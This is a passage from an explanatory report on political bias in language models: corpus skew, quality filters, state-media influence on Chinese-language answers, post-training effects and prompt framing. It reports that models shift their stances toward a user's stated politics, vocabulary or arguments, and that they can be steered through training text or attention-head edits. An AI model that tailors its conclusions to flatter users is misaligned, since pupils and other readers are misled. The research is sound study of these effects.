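| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
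|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents took a political side, compared with 2.46% of the post-training documents, but the political content in the post-training data was more lopsided. Some of that imbalance may come from teaching models to be polite. The most common topics in the political part of the post-training data included clusters with keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respectful", which look like examples of how to handle an insulting request. A conservative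 parent might not object to many of these examples.

The labels were decent but far from perfect. On 2,923 American news articles already rated by people, the method found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On 145 political documents from the Dolma corpus, it found 89% and 81%, respectively. Because it missed more on the left, Ceron and colleagues suspect that the true skew is larger. The method also gave a political label to about 14% of the neutral news articles. The rate must be lower for ordinary web pages, but neutral documents outnumber political ones by nearly 20 to 1 in these corpora, so even a low rate could account for a fair share of the 5.4%. It isn't clear whether more of those false labels were left or right.

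As a cross-check, the researchers matched web addresses in three of the corpora to 94 popular American news sites. Between 80% and 86% of the matched documents came from sites they classed as left-leaning. This is limited support because they counted only documents that the two models had already labelled left or right, and 74 of the 94 sites (79%) were in the left-leaning group to begin with. A site went into that group if it had more left-leaning than right-leaning articles, however many of its articles were neutral.

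Still, all six datasets lean the same way, by a wide enough margin that the first premise is probably true for English text. The exact ratios are much less certain.

### Whether the models follow it

To compare text with models, Ceron and colleagues needed a number for each. They chose eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment, and had another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether each political document supported or opposed a position on each issue. The stance of a corpus on an issue is then

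(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. It runs from −1, if every document that takes a side is opposed, to +1, if every one is in favour. In the Pile, 1,061 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 313 opposed it, so the stance is 748/1,374, or 0.54. On restricting migration, 459 were in favour and 533 against, which gives −0.07. The pretraining corpus with the highest left-to-right ratio in the table is therefore close to evenly split on one of the subjects that schools worry about most.

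To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, which help people find the party closest to their views. One proposed free childcare for at least three days a week. They put each statement to a model in six wordings, with 12 different instructions, 30 times each, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. This reduces the effect of answers that flip with the wording, although the models still had to agree or disagree. The researchers then averaged the answers for each issue to get a model's stance on the same scale from −1 to +1.

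The researchers then calculated Pearson's r, which is 1 when the paired numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no straight-line relationship. The average r was 0.88 across seven pairings of a model with its training data. It ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 for OLMo 3, depending on the stage of training, and was 0.88 for Falcon 2. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the many unusable answers Pythia gave. Five of the seven pairings involve OLMo 3, so the average mostly describes that family of models.

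For several reasons, even a correlation of 0.88 may not show that models follow their training text issue by issue.

Each correlation rests on just eight points, one per issue. Falcon 2's could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98.

The choice of issues also helps to produce a high correlation. The left typically supports four of the eight positions, such as expanded welfare, and the right typically supports the other four, such as restricted migration. If a corpus and a model both lean left, both will tend to score above zero on the first four and below zero on the rest. That alone gives a high correlation, even if the strength of the corpus's stance on each issue is unrelated to the strength of the model's. So much of the 0.88 may reflect only that both lean left. Law and order offers slight evidence of a closer match, because most of the corpora and most of the models had only weak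 stances on it.

It is also hard to show that a model follows its own corpus, because the four pretraining corpora are so alike, with an average correlation of 0.96. RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, so Falcon 2 must match Pythia's training text about as well as its own. Researchers would need corpora that differ more.

The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, was right about 78% of the time when it classified a document as taking a particular side, based on 200 documents that two people had labelled. The two people agreed with each other only moderately, and least about budget cuts. If GPT-5.4 mini has the usual lean, it might misread documents as leaning the same way as the tested models' answers, which would raise the correlation.

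The study covers only English documents and questions, so it doesn't show what a tool that pupils use in Polish or Arabic has learned from text in those languages.

Ceron and colleagues say they found an association, not a cause. They do conclude that the match between data and model is already there by the end of pretraining, because r rises only from 0.91 to 0.96 when OLMo 3 learns from example answers. That seems right about the direction of the stances, but r doesn't measure their size and would stay the same if every stance doubled. The base models gave weak, inconsistent answers and the later versions gave firmer ones, so post-training could still be responsible for much of what a pupil notices.

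### Court cases, and an older corpus

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the argument's conclusion somewhat better support. It uses 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects including abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. One case was about whether states could ban in-person worship during the pandemic. In an earlier survey, 77% of Republicans agreed with the Court on that case, compared with 29% of Democrats.

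For each case, the researchers searched five public corpora for relevant documents and had the language model Llama 3 70B grade how far each document supported the Court's ruling. They also asked eight models 30 times whether they agreed with the ruling. For two versions of an earlier OLMo model, the answers correlated with the training corpus, Dolma, at 0.57 and 0.63. Both correlations are much lower than 0.88, but they are based on 32 data points instead of eight. Statistically, the corpus accounts for about a third to two-fifths of the variation in the models' answers across cases.

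The OLMo models matched Dolma significantly better than they matched Democrats, and they had no significant correlation with any of the surveyed groups. Models that simply leaned left ought to match Democrats at least as well as they match Dolma, so this result suggests that the OLMo models picked up something from the text beyond a general lean.

But GPT-4o also matched Dolma and two other public corpora better than it matched people, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it trained GPT-4o on. So the models may reflect views on these cases found across the English web, whichever copy of the web their developers used. The multilingual BLOOMZ, though, didn't significantly match any of the corpora, and Llama 3 70B matched Democrats about as well as it matched its nearest public corpus. Llama 3 70B also graded the documents, so its own result needs extra caution.

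Xu and colleagues found no significant link between the models' answers and their post-training data, but Ceron and colleagues found a strong one. The two studies used different models and questions. Post-training data may also contain very little about particular court cases, and general attitudes to equality or welfare probably come up more often.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined C4, an older web corpus that Google used for several models, by having language models play people with different outlooks and judge text on 15 political topics. C4 leaned clearly left on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights, but was fairly balanced on economics. Ceron and colleagues, by contrast, found strong opposition to free-market policy in their corpora, with 1,153 documents against it and 397 in favour in RefinedWeb. The difference might come from the corpora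 or from how each team defined an economic position. Either way, "the corpus leans left" is too coarse a description for a school that wants to know about a particular subject.

### Whose writing the filters keep

Engineers discard most of the web when they build a training corpus, so the skew in the corpus could come from the web itself or from their choices about what to keep. The best-known study of this examines a filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, so it describes past practice. The filter was a small program trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of the web. OpenAI used it to favour pages that resembled the first group.

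Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, more urban areas with more graduates. Each effect was modest. Where local house prices were twice as high, a school's average score was about one percentage point higher, and all the measured factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much bigger effect. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by five points.

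Schools in Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher, but that is a raw correlation, and the reason may be that those counties are more urban and better educated. The filter gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news sites, so a high score did not indicate that an article was true.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves, and found mixed evidence that filters favour the well-off. The quality filters selected pages largely by topic. They gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious jobs, but a country's wealth made no significant difference. Several filters also gave low scores to pages from Asia, even though the pages were in English. The filters scored individuals' pages higher than organisations'. When the researchers kept only the top-scoring tenth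 of pages, two of the filters kept pages about God and church at about twice the average rate.

Since then, many developers have begun selecting text for "educational value". *GneissWeb* (2025) describes how the developers of the FineWeb-Edu corpus had Llama 3 70B rate sample pages, trained a smaller program to imitate the ratings, and kept pages that scored at least 3 out of 5. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu and a similar corpus removed about 90% of the data. For a recent model described in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), developers scored text by its suitability for primary and grade school, and kept only the top half and later the top 35%. A biology page about pregnancy is presumably more likely to pass such a filter than a sermon or a forum argument about abortion.

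These filters score pages on style as well as substance. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Scores rose under all three filters they tried, and between 5% and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. People who rated 100 of the documents by the same criteria gave scores 0.77 points lower than the language model did. *Gaperon* (2025) found that another filter, which developers use widely, ranked all the questions from two standard AI tests in the top 5% of documents. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that such filters help by removing bad text rather than by identifying good text.

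Strict filtering also seems to remove some communities' language almost entirely. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. They found it in 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered corpus and 0.0009% in the strictly filtered FineWeb-Edu. These figures are uncertain, because native speakers found features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts they checked. But 13 of 16 filters were more likely to remove this language than mainstream white English. In a school, this could affect how well a tool interprets a pupil's language more than it affects the opinions the tool expresses.

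Filters meant to remove harmful text can also remove mentions of some groups more than others. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) measured how many mentions of named people each of seven filters removed. A blocklist of offensive words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Two quality filters removed more mentions of men than of women.

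None of this shows that filtering made the corpora more left-wing. Ceron and colleagues' figures suggest the opposite, if anything, because the Pile and RefinedWeb, which they describe as the least curated of their pretraining corpora, have the higher left-to-right ratios. Their counts give a ratio of about 2.8 to 1 for the main corpus of OLMo 2, compared with 1.77 to 1 for OLMo 3. A single developer's choices may therefore have changed the ratio considerably between versions, though both still lean left.

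### What the skew might mean

The corpora may lean left because the people who write online do. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 43% of Reddit users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative, and links on Reddit have helped determine what several corpora include. In the full set of human-rated articles from popular American news sites, more also leaned left (1,148) than right (627), a ratio of 1.83, close to the figure for Dolma 3. If so, a corpus that fairly samples published English can still be a poor sample of the public.

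Others suspect that curation affects the politics of the training text. Engineers who treat Wikipedia and mainstream news as models of quality are likely to keep more text by the kind of people who write those sources. The school newspaper study supports this explanation, but the effects it found were small, and the ratios in the less curated corpora don't fit it well. The best test would be to measure the politics of the same collection of web pages before and after filtering, but Ceron and colleagues didn't do this.

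A third view is that some of the skew reflects the evidence. For example, a page that explains climate science and calls for lower emissions counts as support for environmental protection, and therefore as left-leaning. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues in which training models for truthfulness made the larger ones lean further left. That result is consistent with this view, but the "truthful" examples may themselves have leaned left. The argument also doesn't extend to questions of value. Evidence can show what a welfare benefit costs and whom it helps, but it can't settle how generous a country should be.

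The left and right labels could also be misleading for text from outside the United States. Ceron and colleagues instructed the labelling models to treat left as Democratic or progressive and right as Republican or conservative, and gave American examples such as "estate tax" and "death tax". A British page written on the assumption that health care is public might be labelled left-leaning, although most British conservatives would find nothing odd in it.

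These explanations can all be partly true. The first probably accounts for most of the lean's direction, since the lean appears in corpora that different teams filtered in different ways. Curators seem to affect how strong the lean is. The argument from evidence is most convincing on climate and much less convincing on migration or welfare.

### Why not aim for fifty-fifty?

If the training text leans left, the obvious remedy is to split it equally between left and right. An equal split is simple, outsiders could check it, and engineers wouldn't have to decide which side deserves more space. A conservative parent could reasonably say that any other target leaves that decision with the people who produced the skew.

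But it's unclear what should be equal. A corpus can be balanced overall and lopsided on every issue, with too much left-wing text on gender and too much right-wing text on tax. Balancing each issue separately requires choosing whose centre to use, since the midpoint between American parties isn't the midpoint in Sweden or Jordan. The corpus could instead match public opinion, but the public rarely splits evenly. On factual questions, an equal split can create false balance. Ceron and colleagues don't recommend equal representation, pointing out that giving every opinion the same chance would eventually mean including defences of Nazism.

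A classroom tool that has to explain the conservative case on abortion needs enough good conservative writing to learn from, but not necessarily as much as there is left-leaning writing. RefinedWeb contains about 968 million documents, so if 1.38% of them lean right, that is roughly 13 million. Any shortage is more likely to be in writing from particular traditions, or in careful argument as opposed to slogans, and the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents doesn't measure either.

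Balancing the training text would also be a large intervention. To get equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents in RefinedWeb by deletion, a developer would have to remove more than half of the left-leaning ones. Predicting how that would change a model's answers requires experiments that alter the training, not just a correlation.

Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document their training text rather than balance it, so that others can trace a model's behaviour back to it. Developers have mostly been disclosing less. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering in very general terms, and that those for GPT-4, Claude and Grok-2 didn't mention any filtering of harmful text. For now, a school that wants to choose a tool based on its training text usually can't find out what that text contains.

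## What happens to the answers when the training or the instructions change

A school couldn't tell how a model's training text affected its answers even if it could read the whole corpus. Finding out takes experiments, and researchers have now run them on the training text, the example answers, the raters' choices and the wording of questions. They have mostly retrained small models, because outsiders can't retrain the big commercial ones.

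### Adding partisan text to a model

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on how further training changes a model's answers. The researchers took two small models that were already old, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and continued their pretraining on six collections of text. Three came from American news outlets (left, centre and right) and three from Reddit, where the "centre" collection came from forums that weren't about politics. The collections were similar in size, and the researchers filtered out hateful posts. They then placed each new version of the models on the Political Compass, which scores social and economic views from −10 to 10.

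Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The biggest change came when RoBERTa trained on left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved its social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points, and news text moved it by only 0.64 on a 20-point scale. Because the quiz is so sensitive to wording, some of the smaller shifts could be noise. Training on more partisan text, or going over it more times, didn't push the models to the extremes.

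RoBERTa can't hold a conversation, so the researchers tested it by having it fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement". That task is very different from writing the answers a pupil would read. But models of this kind can also work as filters, and Feng and colleagues tested that too. The versions trained on left-leaning text were better at spotting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ people, and those trained on right-leaning text were better when the targets were white people or men, though mostly by only a point or two of accuracy. If a supplier builds a filter on such a model, the training text could affect which messages the tool blocks as well as what it writes.

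### A government's press in the training text

Feng and colleagues picked their text because it was partisan. Developers of commercial models don't select text for that reason, but they collect whatever is freely available online, and in some countries the government controls much of that material. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) traces how this control affects models in six studies, five of them about China.

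The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media, meaning news that the state scripts or selects. One held about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government. The other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. In the first study, they compared both collections with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus of web pages. They counted two documents as a match when they shared enough five-word sequences that human readers generally suspected copying.

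About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Most web pages have nothing to do with politics, and among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ran from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so removing those sites from the corpus would leave most of this text in. Waight and colleagues also point out that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia, a source developers value highly, by about 41 to 1. However, that ratio compares documents identified by copied wording with pages identified by web address. When they searched for wording copied from Chinese Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio was still about 12 to 1.

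OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so in the second study researchers looked for traces of this text in the companies' models. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words each that were especially typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced something very close to the rest. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the general Chinese web. Their training data therefore probably included this material, although a model can memorise a slogan without becoming more favourable to the government that wrote it.

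The third study tested that directly. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining to make three versions. One was trained on news scripted by the government, another on state-controlled news that the government hadn't scripted, matched for topic and date, and the third on a random sample of other Chinese web text. All three then received the same post-training in English. The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra pretraining made no difference, the new version's answer would be judged more favourable 50% of the time.

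After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also raised that share, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 pages of general web text both said that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles replied that China is a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy". The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

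This is good evidence that such text can change a model's stance, but weaker evidence of how much it has changed any commercial model. Llama 2 had learned so little Chinese that a few thousand articles may have supplied much of what it knew about Chinese politics. It was also trained on them last, and models tend to be influenced more by text they are trained on later. The 80% figure is how often an answer was more favourable, so a slightly warmer sentence counts the same as a complete reversal. On the other hand, commercial models have probably been trained on far more than 6,400 such documents.

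### The same question in two languages

If text in a language mostly affects answers in that language, a commercial model should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language, and nine research assistants picked the answer that was more favourable to its subject without knowing which language each was originally in. They chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

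The researchers could test more models by using a language model as the judge instead of people. The Chinese answer was the more favourable one in 72.6% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o, and in 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. The gap was wider for each company's larger model. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

The fifth study used questions from real people who had mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, and found the same pattern. The researchers also read 98 real Chinese-language conversations about Chinese politics. In nearly half of them, people asked the chatbot to write something, typically a school essay or a document for work. A pupil who gets an essay this way may hand in the chatbot's view of the government without ever asking for it.

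The last study went beyond China. It covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so each country's own media should supply much of the text in that language. Four models answered 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, once in the national language and once in English. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, the two answers differed little or the local-language answer was slightly more critical.

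Waight, Yang and colleagues repeated the main tests on models current in 2026 and reported the results on their paper's companion website, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. Across 38 countries this time, the correlation between press freedom and how much answers in the local language favoured the government was −0.89. That is a very regular pattern, although a correlation doesn't show how big the gaps are. After two years of safety work and better training, every newer model still answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed the state-media phrases much more often than the older ones had.

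### Other reasons the languages might differ

The simplest alternative explanation is that people who write in Chinese think better of China than people who write in English do, regardless of censorship. The Llama experiment partly supports this, because even the random web text made the model somewhat more favourable. But scripted news had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news about similar events, which general patriotism doesn't explain very well. Patriotism would also have to be greater wherever the press is less free. That may be the case if people there rarely read criticism of their government or are careful about what they post, but then control of the media is still part of the cause.

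Or English may be the odd one out, if English-speaking writers are unusually harsh about governments of this kind. Waight and colleagues checked this by comparing each national language with Spanish, and then with Chinese, in place of English. The pattern held in every case but one, which was Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese as the comparison. They also asked about the United States and China in all the national languages. Warmth towards those two countries generally didn't follow press freedom in the same way, so it isn't that some languages just produce warmer answers about everyone. (Models did tend to be somewhat kinder about China in the languages of countries with less press freedom.)

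Developers might also have post-trained their models more thoroughly in some languages than in others. A model could, for example, have learned to be careful about political leaders in English but not in Urdu. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's region of origin affects its training text, the languages it supports and the moderation rules applied to it, and that outsiders can hardly separate these. Waight and colleagues compared a model with itself in two languages, which rules out differences between companies but not differences in how one company handled each language.

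Another possible explanation, though a weaker one, is that models guess from the language who is asking and tell that person what they'd like to hear. If so, the language should also pull answers on other subjects towards local opinion. But in tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, asking GPT-5.4 in the local language brought its answers on general values no closer to those of the people who speak it. The training text explains this contrast better, because a government controls writing about itself most tightly, so one would expect its influence to show up there.

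Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that media control best explains the results of all six. That seems right for China, because they traced wording from the government's scripts into a corpus and then showed how it affects a model. For the other countries they have only the correlation and the checks on it, so they are arguing partly by analogy with China.

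These effects can occur without anyone interfering with a model on purpose, but governments can also require companies to restrict its answers. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models. When Waight and colleagues compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answers about China were more favourable for 99% of questions, in English as well as in Chinese. A school that switches to English to avoid the language effect would still get those answers from a tool built on DeepSeek.

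### A class with two languages

Suppose a class is studying how governments handle protests, and some pupils from Pakistani families ask the school's chatbot about Pakistan's government in Urdu while the rest ask in English. Urdu is one of the 37 languages, and Pakistan is in the lowest of the five press-freedom categories. The pupils using Urdu may well read a kinder account of the government than their classmates do. They would have no reason to suspect it, and neither would a teacher who doesn't read Urdu. The gap should be smaller for Polish or Romanian, whose countries are in the middle of the press-freedom table. The audit provides no direct evidence about Arabic, Spanish or French, because too many countries share them.

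The studies compared answers with each other, not with the facts, so they can't show whether the English answer is more accurate than the other. English-language writing about Pakistan has gaps too, and much of it is by people who have never been there. A family who left because of the government and a family who support it could each object to one of the two answers.

A supplier could remove the difference by translating every question into English before the model sees it. Waight and colleagues note that this would hide the difference without addressing the influence on the text. It would also give every pupil answers about their family's country based on the English-language web.

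With very little equipment, teachers can have two pupils ask the same question in different languages, translate both answers into the language of the lesson, and let the class work out what each one leaves out. This is roughly what the researchers did, and it makes quite a good lesson about sources. It doesn't help the pupil who asks alone at home. One pair of answers can also differ by chance, so it's worth asking several times.

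### Example answers and raters' choices

Post-training turns a model trained on all this text into a chatbot with a default answer. Ceron and colleagues' correlations suggested that the direction of a model's stances exists before this stage, but couldn't show how far post-training moves those stances. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Value Drifts* by saving copies of models throughout post-training and questioning each one.

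The researchers used four small base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3. The 550 questions covered 11 topics, including abortion and immigration, and came from what people in 75 countries had wanted to discuss with chatbots. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The models wrote five free-form answers per question, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

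Training on example answers changed the model's own answers substantially and quickly. The researchers compared two popular public collections of examples. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chatbot, while Alpaca contains instructions and replies that a language model generated. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and that probability neared its peak within the first 9% of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca hardly changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

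The models were learning the stances most common in their training examples. In WildChat, 72.3% of the relevant replies were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive, whatever the topic. People use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was put together to teach values. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, so a developer who trains on WildChat copies another company's caution without necessarily noticing. A classroom tool's careful, two-sided answer about immigration could have come from such data. This also gives more weight to the finding that the political material in OLMo 3's example answers leaned further left than its pretraining text.

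Bhatia and colleagues then studied preference training. They concluded that training on two standard public collections of paired answers barely changed the models' stances. This seems to be because the two answers in a pair usually took much the same position. Raters had chosen between a long answer and a short one, or a friendly one and a stiff one, and a model can't learn a view on abortion from those choices.

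"Barely" suits abortion, where support rose by 5 to 11 points depending on the training method, but it is a bit strong for climate change. There, two of the three methods raised support by 20 and 27 points, more than the example answers in Alpaca had for immigration.

To see what preference training could do with a clearer signal, the researchers made their own pairs. For 9,453 prompts, a large model wrote one answer in favour of something and one against, and the researchers labelled one side as the better answer throughout. The result now depended on the method. The classic version, known as PPO, adjusts the model to maximise

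average score − β × (distance from the model before this stage)

where β sets how heavily the developer penalises drift. At the usual setting, PPO left support for immigration almost unchanged, whichever side the pairs favoured. With pairs that favoured immigration, a newer method, DPO, raised support by 53 points. With pairs that opposed it, the model moved only part of the way, because it had started out with few opposing answers to build on. A third method, SimPO, raised support by 15 points from the same pairs that had given DPO its 53.

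So two developers could collect the same choices from the same raters and end up with chatbots that answer differently about immigration, because of a technical setting that neither thought of as political. The resemblance that Santurkar and colleagues noticed between OpenAI's models and its raters may also owe less to the raters' own opinions than to the example answers the models were first trained on, unless the raters were choosing between answers that really disagreed.

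These were small models, and the big companies' unpublished preference data may contain sharper contrasts than the public collections. But Bhatia and colleagues mention a later post by Engels and colleagues that found a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini, so example answers are probably important for larger models too.

### Principles a developer writes down

The changes that Alpaca and WildChat produced were accidental, but developers can also choose a stance deliberately. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the character traits on which the company has trained its Claude models since early 2024. Each trait is written in the first person, as if Claude were describing itself. During training, Anthropic rewards answers that come closer to these traits.

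One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to give information or discuss different perspectives on abortion, gun control, immigration and social justice instead of offering opinions. A third is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints. Anthropic calls the process experimental and says it revises the traits regularly.

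For the 14-year-old asking whether abortion should be legal, these traits point fairly clearly to an answer that sets out the arguments without taking a side. Many schools would be happy with that. It is still a choice, and a parent who believes abortion is killing, or one who believes access to it is a basic right, could object that saying reasonable people differ on the question concedes too much to the other side.

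One trait, which describes the model's role as "to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs", fits a classroom less well. That restraint is sensible for an adult who wants a quick answer, but part of a teacher's job is to challenge what pupils believe. If a pupil writes that all migrants are criminals, most teachers would want the tool to do more than lay out some objective data. A supplier that builds a tutor on Claude may therefore have to counteract this trait.

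Anthropic's standards for political answers apply to its own products, and businesses that build on Claude can set it up to reflect other values within Anthropic's usage policy. A school that reads Anthropic's principles therefore learns the starting point, which the supplier of its classroom tool may have changed.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority, so that some rules are fixed and others are defaults that a business customer or a user can change. On contested subjects, the default in the 2025 versions is an objective point of view. Anthropic's traits describe the sort of character the company wants, while a school can more easily find out from the Model Spec who can overrule what. In both cases, the school still has to ask the supplier which defaults it has kept.

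Anthropic's post gives Claude's scores on a test of even-handedness, but those scores reflect the traits, the rest of the training and the system prompt together, so they don't measure how well training on the traits works by itself. Isolating the effect of the traits would require training the same model without them. Bhatia and colleagues made a similar comparison for example answers, but outsiders can't do this for Claude.

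### Instructions, and what the pupil's words do

Suppliers can change the system prompt in minutes, so how far it shifts an answer matters to schools. Anthropic says its own system prompt can make "a substantial difference" to Claude's responses, including on political subjects, but that it isn't foolproof. The company gives no figure for the size of the difference.

Some indirect evidence comes from studies in which researchers told a model whom to speak for, much as a line in a system prompt might. In Tao and colleagues' tests, naming Jordan moved GPT-4o's answers much closer to Jordanian values, but naming Finland moved them further from Finnish ones. So one line can change answers a great deal, and not always in the intended direction. But telling a model to be neutral is a different kind of instruction from telling it to be Jordanian. A supplier could easily measure the effect of a neutrality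 instruction by running the same few hundred questions with and without it.

The effect of what users write is better studied. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious subjects in the United States, Britain and Australia. They began with neutrally worded questions from national election surveys, then changed the vocabulary, the assumptions or the information given about the person asking. The models answered both on a five-point scale and in free text.

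To test vocabulary, the researchers wrote each question twice, once about "undocumented migrants" and once about "illegal immigrants", for example. Across all ten models, the choice of words moved the answer by an average of 0.74 points on the five-point scale, towards the side that uses those words. It reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed models. Most schools' tools probably run on closed models, so the lower figure is more relevant, but it still means a reversal on about one question in 24.

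Assumptions built into the question had a larger effect than vocabulary, 1.14 points on average. For example, before asking what the policy should be, one version of a question might mention pressure on public services and the other migrants' contribution to economic growth. The researchers acknowledge that these pairs differ in more than tone. A model may agree that migrants contribute to growth because the statement is true, without changing its position on borders. This makes the effect of assumptions harder to interpret than the effect of vocabulary.

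In the worksheet from the first section, pupils asked about abortion in three ways. Two of the questions, "Why do people want to control women's bodies?" and "Is it wrong to kill unborn babies?", each use one side's vocabulary and assumptions. If this study's findings also hold for abortion, the two pupils who ask them will tend to get answers that lean towards what they already seemed to think, and each may come away believing that the computer agrees. Giving every pupil the same neutral question would avoid some of this.

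The third test gave the models a short biography of the user, varying politics, race, gender, age and education across 2,700 profiles. Every model with enough usable answers shifted toward the user's stated politics, whether liberal or conservative. Stated politics mattered far more than race, gender, age or education. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite a study by Soares and colleagues that found much the same with left- and right-wing users in Brazil.

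A tool that remembers earlier conversations or holds a profile of each pupil could produce this effect without the pupil doing anything. Adapting to a pupil has some merit, and good teachers do it too, but they change the explanation and the examples while keeping the same conclusion. These models changed the stance itself. The researchers didn't test how this affects the people reading the answers, so we don't know whether it creates echo chambers.

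In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), models also shifted towards a position after the user supplied an argument for it. That could spoil a debate exercise in which a pupil pastes in a draft speech and asks whether it's right. Asking for the best objections would probably be more useful.

Even so, models often keep the same stance when the prompt changes. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues, using several prompting methods, including a brief counterargument and translation. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue (55%), the stance never changed. Among the models tested in translation, changing the language had more effect than any other method. Stances changed most easily in a model from Mistral and usually stayed the same in Grok-3-mini. A supplier that switches to a cheaper model could therefore make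 the tool's stances easier or harder for pupils to change, even if its default answers look the same.

The direction of the language effect is harder to predict. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models in 14 languages with 11 variations of the prompt, and English produced the most left-libertarian answers. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Clash of Languages* that no language has a fixed political lean, possibly because the two studies used different models and questions. A school would have to test a particular tool in the languages its pupils use.

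In the same study, the researchers also shifted the political slant of the models' answers without retraining the models or changing the prompt. They did this by altering the output of selected internal components, called attention heads, while the model was writing its answer. The method worked in several languages. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers could do the same, and a school that asks its supplier only for the system prompt wouldn't find out.

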